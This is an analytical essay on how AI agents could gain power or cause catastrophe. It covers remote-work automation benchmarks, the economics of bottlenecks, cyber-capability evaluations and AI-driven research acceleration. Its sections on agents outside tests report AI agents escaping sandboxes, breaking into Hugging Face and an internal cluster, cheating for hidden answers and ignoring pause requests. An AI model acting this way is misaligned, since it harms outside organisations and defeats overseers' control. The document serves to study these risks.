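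An AI with few new research ideas might still keep the self-improvement loop going. In a discussion under *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (Herd, 2025), Vladimir Nesov suggested that a reliable agent could improve AI systems with established engineering methods until it developed the creativity it lacked. The strongest objection, which he also raised, is that the lack of new ideas might cancel the agent's speed advantage. Research led by humans would then remain faster, and the supply of computing power would still largely determine the pace of progress.

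The generalist has more general agency than either of the others, but a single copy is the least dangerous of the three. The world already contains billions of competent people, and hardly any of them could cause a catastrophe alone. Many copies together could be more dangerous. Drexler observes that superhuman competence today is found in organisations, and a hundred thousand copies that cooperate well would amount to a very large one. If companies and governments gave such copies most of their work, humans could lose control even if no individual AI were superhuman. That route needs widespread deployment, which takes longer than a break-in and gives people more chances to object.

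General agency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm. It matters most for a lasting takeover, because the system would have to deal with opponents and accidents that nobody foresaw. The hacker and the researcher could both contribute to a takeover, but people or other systems would have to supply the other abilities it requires.

### Capability, power and access

All three cases depend on what the system can access. This point is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguishes capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argues that safety work should concentrate on keeping capability from turning into power. A brilliant system with no access to bank accounts, weapons or control rooms has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with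 important ones, so an obviously unreliable system would not be given important roles.

The history of electrification gives this some support. In his keynote published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan recalls that factory owners gained little from replacing their steam engines with electric generators. They benefited only when they reorganised their buildings and workforce around the new technology, which took about 40 years. If AI systems gain responsibility that slowly, people should have time to notice which ones misuse it.

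Some skills are themselves ways of gaining access. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob whose aims differ from his own. This is normally fine, because he doesn't give Bob the company's bank details and the law discourages theft. If Bob were a much better hacker, he could get into the account anyway, perhaps without anyone knowing. Hacking differs in this way from a skill like surgery, which a surgeon can use only if a hospital lets her in. Persuasion works like hacking when the barrier is a person.

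This reply weakens the case for relying on access controls, but it doesn't show that capability is the same as power. Carlsmith stresses that an AI hacker's success depends on the defences it faces at the time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. The hacker also can't reach a machine with no network connection unless someone carries the attack inside. Owners can cut off stolen access, which is a greater obstacle for an attacker who needs years of access to rule than for one who may need only an hour to destroy something. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a takeover than a single devastating attack.

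It is weakest against the AI researcher. Developers already give research agents access to code and computing power, which they need to do the work, so there may be no barrier left to break. AI as Normal Technology also makes an exception here. Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He says he isn't very worried about that prospect, but it is the case that the indirect version of the argument is about.

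## How much economic and strategic activity can be done through a computer?

An AI agent that can act only through a computer is limited in roughly the same way as a person working from home. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home. These jobs account for 46% of wages because they pay more on average.

### Jobs that people can do from home

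Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US government database in which workers describe what their occupations involve. They ruled out an occupation if its workers typically go outdoors every day, if operating vehicles or machinery is very important to it, or if its workers use email less than once a month, among other conditions. They then counted the people employed in the remaining occupations. Most managers, teachers, programmers and lawyers were in these occupations, while most farm, construction and factory workers were not.

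The measure counts each job either entirely or not at all. A nurse may spend hours on records that she could complete anywhere, but none of that time is counted. The measure includes all of a teacher's work, although teachers who taught six-year-olds by video in 2020 may not have been able to do all of it.

The 37% figure also measures where a worker has to be, which is not quite the same as what can be done through a computer. A power station operator has to go to the control room, so the job isn't counted, but much of the work is reading screens and sending commands. An intruder on the station's network might be able to send the same commands. For assessing danger, 37% is therefore too low in some industries, including a few of the most important ones.

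Estimates of exposure to AI start from tasks instead of whole jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. It estimates that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 37%, because a person still does an exposed task, only faster, and a job can be highly exposed even if nobody could hand it over to an AI.

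Newer estimates use records of what people do with AI. Davar's *באוקטובר חל גידול של 52% במספר דורשי העבודה ממקצועות שמשלבים בינה מלאכותית* (2026) describes a study in which Israel's Employment Service matched Anthropic's data on the use of Claude to 304 tasks in 76 occupations. In clerical and technical occupations, among others, people used AI only as an aid in 56% to 68% of the tasks. Software development was the only group in which people handed work over to AI more often than they got help with it, doing so in 56% of observed use. This fits the skeptics' view that agents are strong at code and much weaker elsewhere. But the data come from one company's product, which programmers particularly like, and they show what people chose to delegate, which may be less than the system could do.

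### Work that agents can do now

The fact that a person can do a job remotely doesn't tell us whether an agent can. The most direct evidence on agents is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer started with, and the finished product. They narrowed 550 initial projects to 240, including architecture, product design, animation, data analysis and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

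Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by a majority vote of three reviewers. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that reviewers agree with one another about 94% of the time.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human reviewers with an AI judge. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers had passed 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions for a bathroom redesign included an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the project in 3D software and look around to catch this, and agents are still bad at operating such software.

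At the launch in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, according to Scale AI. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 41.3% for the newest version, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reports the same figures from the public leaderboard of 10 November. The 95% failure rate from April describes an earlier generation of agents.

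The rise works out to one doubling about every three months, the same rate the Center for AI Safety gives. That pace can't continue for long, because the score can't pass 100%. The estimate also depends heavily on a single model, since no other had passed 22%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that model's lead, because with 240 projects the sampling error on its score of 41.3% is about six points either way.

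Some of the improvement came from better working conditions for the agents. The spending limit per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 by July, and to $150 for Fable 5. The $150 limit is not far below the median freelancer's fee. By July, the testers also gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one, and a second agent to criticise drafts. The Center for AI Safety says the critic helps, but it has not yet worked out how much of the gain came from extra spending. This matters a great deal for forecasting what agents will do in ordinary use, but less for estimating danger, because a determined attacker or a large AI company would supply good working conditions too.

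The index also leaves out much remote work. It has no projects that involve talking to the client or whose success shows only after months. It excludes back-end programming (the parts of a website or service that users don't see) because reviewers couldn't easily check it on their platform. Leaving out client conversations probably raises the agents' score, while leaving out back-end programming probably lowers it. The 41.3% figure therefore can't be taken as even a rough estimate of the share of all remote work that agents can do.

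In a result from July, agents working on freelance projects did not fail more often as the work got longer for humans. They still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This makes it hard to extrapolate from METR's chart to the rest of the economy, because a time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to which of these other jobs agents will be able to do next.

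### Why office tasks give higher scores

AI looks much more capable on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the AI's results with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. That same autumn, the best agent scored 2.5% on freelance projects. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for its own GPT-5.2.

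Later scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 in June. The score is a relative rating, like a chess player's, so it shows which model is ahead but not how often a professional's client would be satisfied with its work.

Most of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the kinds of work they include. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The projects in their own test are whole commissions, and many require the agent to produce video, sound or 3D models that fit together. For example, an agent that can write an excellent report on a house may still draw the house with its windows in different places in different views.

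Neither test covers finding the client, working out what the client wants or gathering the right files, which together make up a large part of many jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would not show that an agent could take over a whole profession.

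### Why a share is not an impact

The home-working estimate and the latest freelance score are both close to 40%, but they measure different things, so the similarity does not mean that AI is about to transform 40% of the economy. Even if that share were correct, we could not tell from it how much total output would rise.

Suppose that agents make 40% of tasks ten times faster and leave the rest alone. Take a consultant who works alone and whose projects take 100 hours, with every task done in sequence. The 40 hours of fast tasks shrink to 4 and the other 60 hours stay as they were, so a project now takes 64 hours. The consultant gets through projects 1.56 times as fast:

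1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56

Even if the agents did their part instantly, the gain would be only 1.67 times. The remaining 60 hours are the bottleneck, a needed input that limits the total gain because it does not speed up with the rest.

Other kinds of production are more forgiving. A drug company with very cheap simulations could run far more of them and discard weak candidates early, so that it needs fewer laboratory tests for each successful drug. Here more of the fast input partly makes up for a shortage of the slow one. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is the fast input raised to the power of its share, multiplied by the slow input raised to the power of its own. If the fast input has a share of 0.4 and increases tenfold, output rises 2.5 times:

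10^0.4 = 2.5

Output has no ceiling in this case. A millionfold increase in the fast input would multiply output by about 250, even if the slow input never changed.

The elasticity of substitution measures this difference. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. At zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and extra lorries are useless. At one, the Cobb-Douglas formula applies. When the inputs are perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite. A common formula covers all these cases, with A for the fast input, B for the slow one, and σ for the elasticity:

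output = (0.4 × A^ρ + 0.6 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The formula has to be taken as a limit when σ is zero or one. With B fixed at 1, it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if A rises tenfold | Output if A rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | no ceiling |
| Infinite | 4.6 times | no ceiling |

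The consultant's result matches the row for 0.5. It is better than the row for zero because the consultant can spend the time saved on the slow tasks. If a colleague who was already working at full capacity did the slow tasks, and every project needed a fixed amount of work from each of them, output would not rise.

Much of the disagreement about how far AI can speed up the economy is therefore about whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below one, and a good estimate for one industry may be wrong for another. The elasticity probably also rises over time, as companies reorganise around a fast tool the way factories did around electricity. The same dispute arises over AI research, where the slow input may be computing power.

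In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned that their number is not the share of output that would continue during a lockdown. People may work better or worse at home, and jobs that can be done there often depend on jobs that can't. For example, an architect can draw at home, but the drawings earn very little if nobody is building.

Employment records also show that little can be concluded from an occupation's exposure to AI alone. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, reports that American occupations with more exposure to AI had faster employment growth between 2005 and 2023, with no substantial change in average wages. Most of that period came before capable language models, so this is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. More recently, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related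 freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. In Israel, the number of job seekers from software development had more than tripled since October 2022, according to Davar. AI may have contributed, but so may a hiring slump after the pandemic boom.

Bottlenecks protect against some dangers more than others. A group that wants to outproduce the rest of the world needs to speed up almost everything, so every slow step holds it back. An attacker who wants to stop a city's water supply doesn't need to raise output, and the pumps may account for a tiny share of the economy. Access to systems that make up a small share of GDP can therefore be enough to do great harm, and producing a large share doesn't necessarily give anyone control.

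### Strategic activity

Control depends more on a few activities that let states and large organisations get their way. Nobody has built an equivalent of the Remote Labor Index for these activities. GDPval includes office work in finance and government, but writing good memos is a small part of running a treasury or an army. Military tests are often secret, and the public cases are mostly ones that somebody found memorable. The table is therefore a judgment based on how these activities normally work.

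| Activity | Parts that run through computers | Parts that need people or machines | Public evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Reading messages, searching images, writing assessments | Recruiting informants, placing sensors, persuading leaders to act | Moderate for image analysis; poor for judgment |
| Finance | Trading, payments, credit decisions | Banks and courts that honour claims; goods to buy | Good for narrow trading systems; limited for agents with wide discretion |
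| Communications | Writing, translating, targeting and sending messages | An audience that believes them and acts | Fairly good for persuasion in experiments; poor for political outcomes |
| Logistics | Planning routes, ordering stock, tracking shipments | Vehicles, ports, fuel, drivers and repairs | Good for planning; much weaker for whole operations |
| Command of forces | Combining reports, proposing targets, sending orders | Soldiers who obey; weapons that move and fire | Mostly exercises and secret or partial accounts of wars |

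Intelligence analysis is the closest of the five to ordinary office work. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described how an American army corps used the Maven software in exercises. With it, about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of about 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a war, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would help a small group act without people who might refuse.

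Money seems even easier to control from a computer, but using it can still depend on people and governments. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer almost $1 billion. Banks stopped most of the transfers, but about $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and accomplices moved it through casinos. The thieves needed people to open the accounts and collect the cash. Governments can also block access to much larger sums. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which Russia still legally owned but could no longer spend.

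A false message can have large effects before anyone checks it. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell sharply. Prices recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House had denied the story. A lie that people have to believe for years is harder to sustain, because opponents can reply.

Logistics fits the consultant's arithmetic unusually well. During the Gulf crisis of 1991, American forces used an AI planning program called DART to schedule the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It produced plans in hours that had previously taken weeks, but the ships still took just as long to cross the sea. Better planning can avoid wasted voyages, so the elasticity isn't zero, but it can't replace the ships.

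Command of armed forces depends most on obedience. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had every official channel of command. The coup collapsed after three days, partly because the KGB's own Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In March 2022, hackers released a fake video in which Ukraine's president told his soldiers to surrender. He quickly posted a denial, and there was no sign that any units had laid down their arms. An AI system that took over a command network would also have to get soldiers to obey, and its orders would look more suspicious the more they differed from what the soldiers expected.

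Soldiers can refuse an order to storm a parliament, and weapons that take orders directly from a network weaken this protection. Most of the drones in the war in Ukraine still have a human pilot, who can refuse, though software increasingly handles the last part of the flight. The drones also need people to charge them, arm them and carry them to the front.

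## How much harm could cyber operations do on their own?

A cyberattack doesn't require soldiers or weapons crews, so it is the most likely way for a software agent to do great damage directly. The size of that damage depends on how well agents can break into networks and on what a break-in leads to. Since the start of 2026, testers have learned a lot about agents' ability to break in, but the best guide to the consequences is still the damage that human attackers have done.

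### Results on undefended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network named The Last Ones. An agent starts with access to the network and has to explore it and take full control, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

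AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it. No model had completed it when Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported OpenAI's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview then did so in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

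| Model and test | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, result in May | 3 of 10 | no completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

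A more important limit is that nobody defends these networks. They also lack common security tools, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI separately measures time horizons on narrower cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, measured from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase in a year. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

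Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. AISI can no longer use its test to find out, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a spending limit that AISI had deliberately set low.

Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it also means two companies reached this level within weeks of each other.

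Similar models may follow without the same safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, criminals could have a model like Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, though AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

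### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

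OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. It settled on Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The strongest evidence comes from long tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version too. That took another 12 hours. Astra also went from ordinary user access to full control of a well-protected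 operating system within 12 hours.

Astra's perfect score on a public test called ExploitBench is less informative, because OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it remembered.

The security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

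OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. But the targets they describe are mostly browsers, phones, databases and operating systems. An attacker might have to get through such software to reach a power station, and would then still need to know how to shut the station down. The Critical label therefore describes a stage of an attack much better than the resulting harm.

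OpenAI lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It considers both criminals who misuse the model and a model that attacks without permission. To study the second risk, OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard task would attack nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But a model that behaves well in one kind of test may not in another. Later that month, AISI reported simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

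### What agents have done outside the tests

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified victims.

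The harm was stolen information. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. People had chosen the targets and the purpose, so Claude served as cheap labour for spies. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was different because nobody had asked for it.

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, where they have to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. On 8 July, agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet gained access to it. They found exposed passwords on 10 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

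Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 attacking agents, among some 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of servers.

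The damage to customers was small by comparison. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test or a similar one, and some records of searches. The agents could probably have done much more harm with the access they had. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence about how much a destructive agent could have done.

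Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords and learned that it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service to communicate, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

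This effort gained the agents nothing on the test. Most had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the scoring did not do. The agents were also poorly coordinated, and some ignored requests to pause while their activity blocked other agents' work.

Much of what the public knows about the weeks before and after the attack comes from OpenAI. Fortune points out that the company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

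Other developers have had similar accidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In one case, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

AISI, whose job is to test for this, had its own incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. Ten of the 122 runs had included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. These cases make it hard to blame the July attack on one careless company or one strange model, but they don't show lasting damage.

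### The record of human attackers

No agent has yet matched the worst attacks by people. Four of the best known give an idea of how break-ins turn into harm.

| Attack | What happened | Harm and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers cut power through three regional electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Malware shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
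| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware aimed at Ukraine destroyed data at companies around the world | About $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate; weeks of disruption for some companies |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminals locked the company's office computers, and it shut its fuel pipeline as a precaution | Five days of closure, local fuel shortages and a ransom of about $4.4 million |

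None of these attacks caused a confirmed death. Hospitals are more vulnerable because even a delayed blood test can harm a patient. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a 2024 ransomware attack on a testing company had contributed to one patient's death.

In each case, people limited the harm by working around the computers. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations in 2015 and switched the power back on by hand. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya with the help of a single copy of essential data in Ghana, which survived only because a power cut happened to have disconnected it. An attack on many companies at once would hit some that had no surviving copy.

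The record might understate the danger if the attackers were holding back, but restraint does not fully explain the limited harm. Later analysis of the 2016 attack suggested that the attackers had also meant to disable protective equipment, which could have led to physical damage when engineers restored the power. That part failed because of mistakes in the malware.

### Speed, intensity and control

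Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, offered a general explanation for such disappointments in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A cyber operation secretly turns someone else's system against its owner, so the attacker has to learn how the system works without being caught. As a result, improving the operation's speed, the intensity of its effects or the attacker's control over them tends to make the other two worse.

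Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The 2015 power cut took about 19 months to prepare and lasted a few hours. NotPetya had much larger effects, but the attackers lost control of them. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

AI agents that provide expert skill at low cost should make attacks faster. Finding flaws and writing the tools to exploit them once took specialists months, and Astra did both for a browser in less than two days. Other delays depend on the victim. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to log in, or learn how a particular plant operates without being able to practise on its equipment.

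Cheap skill could also increase intensity, because an attacker can prepare operations against many targets at the same time. But preparing many secret operations makes discovery more likely. Suppose an attacker has to stay hidden in 100 power companies until the day of the attack, and each company independently has a 5% chance of noticing. The chance that none of them notices is:

0.95^100 = 0.6%

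If each of 100 companies had only a 1% chance of noticing the attack, the chance that none of them noticed would be about 37%. One company that notices can warn the other 99, so skill at staying hidden matters more as the number of targets grows. In Irregular's tests, Astra improved least at this skill. These numbers could be higher or lower against defenders who respond and have their own AI systems.

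There is little sign yet that agents improve control over a cyber operation. Before the July attack, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service they were using and caused an outage, which alerted the security team. Hundreds of agents can search for flaws faster than one person can, but any one of them can expose the operation.

The trilemma may offer less protection against an attacker who doesn't mind losing control. A state usually wants an attack to hit its enemy, spare its own companies and stop when ordered. A terrorist group might accept damage anywhere, and so might an AI system pursuing only some unrelated goal. Such an attacker still has to avoid early discovery, but doesn't have to keep the damage from spreading beyond the target, as it did with NotPetya.

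### The argument for a catastrophic cyber agent

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the most direct case that agents could cause a catastrophe through networks alone. The argument is about agents that a military builds to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and it does not assume superintelligence.

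Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim AI cyber agents at electricity, water and fuel, since threatening those services gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. If an agent then escaped control, it could copy itself across many networks and restore any copies that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar argue that such an agent, unlike a rogue tank, would not be limited by fuel.

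In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with its access. AI has since done part of that stage in the espionage campaign and on AISI's networks. The self-copying agent remains much more speculative. Dubber and Lazar accept that running a large model across scattered, unreliable machines would be slow and difficult, but they call this an engineering problem that might take a few years to solve. Whether an agent could keep itself running without people's help is a separate and large question.

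They also consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for real operations. They answer that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield. Even the simple malware in the 2017 NotPetya and WannaCry attacks did more than $14 billion of damage without adapting to anything. This is a good answer for malware that only has to spread, but keeping a city's water off for a month is a different task because engineers would be trying to turn it back on.

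The argument is weakest on how much harm cyber operations could do on their own. Dubber and Lazar borrow a definition of catastrophe that starts at the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. But their worked example is an agent that deletes a country's voter records shortly before an election. They don't estimate how many services an agent would have to stop, or for how long, to kill as many people as the tsunami did. The manual controls and paper backups they propose would work by keeping outages short.

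### How bad the outcome could be

AI agents could plausibly cause severe harm. Human attackers have already done billions of dollars of damage with worse tools than those of 2026, and agents make the skilled work cheaper. In tests, agents have at least partly shown every ability needed for an attack on the scale of NotPetya, or for several such attacks at once.

A catastrophic financial loss is plausible too, though NotPetya cost only about a tenth of Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Lloyd's estimated the cost at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The scenario was a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but it describes a plausible way for a digital attack to cause a loss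 of that size.

Causing a million deaths would be much harder. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 cut power to about 4.5 million homes and businesses, many of them for days in freezing weather. The state's official count was 246 deaths, though some researchers think the true number was several times higher. A million deaths would take a far wider or longer outage, and no cyberattack has come close to causing one. That doesn't prove it can't happen, particularly if agents can attack many operators together, but the tests of 2026 measure how agents get into systems and provide little evidence on this question.

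A cyberattack might also lead to mass death by starting a war. Schneier thinks the July attack would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. Even with no government involvement to conceal, the victim took several days to learn who had attacked it. If something similar happened to a military network during a crisis, leaders might have much less time to decide how to respond. People would still decide to fight, so this route isn't purely digital, but the agent could start a war without intending to.

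The claim that cyber operations alone could cause irreversible harm on a civilisational scale has the least support. Attackers can permanently destroy data that has no backup, and physical damage to large power transformers can take more than a year to repair. These losses are terrible for the people affected, but a society can recover from them. Keeping control of systems is even harder than doing lasting damage, because owners can cut off stolen access.

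The situation is different if the network belongs to the company that built the agent. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's internal systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which they used in pursuit of a test score. An agent with longer-term aims could use the same kind of access for the tampering Anthropic had in mind when it wrote its misalignment threshold.

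## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The more of its research a company hands to AI systems, the more harm an agent inside that company could do. Outsiders have found it hard to judge how much research companies have handed over, because nearly all the figures came from the companies themselves. In November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, after receiving what it called unprecedented access to the company's internal data.

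### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic shared in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, counts of merged code, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it hadn't asked to.

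The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

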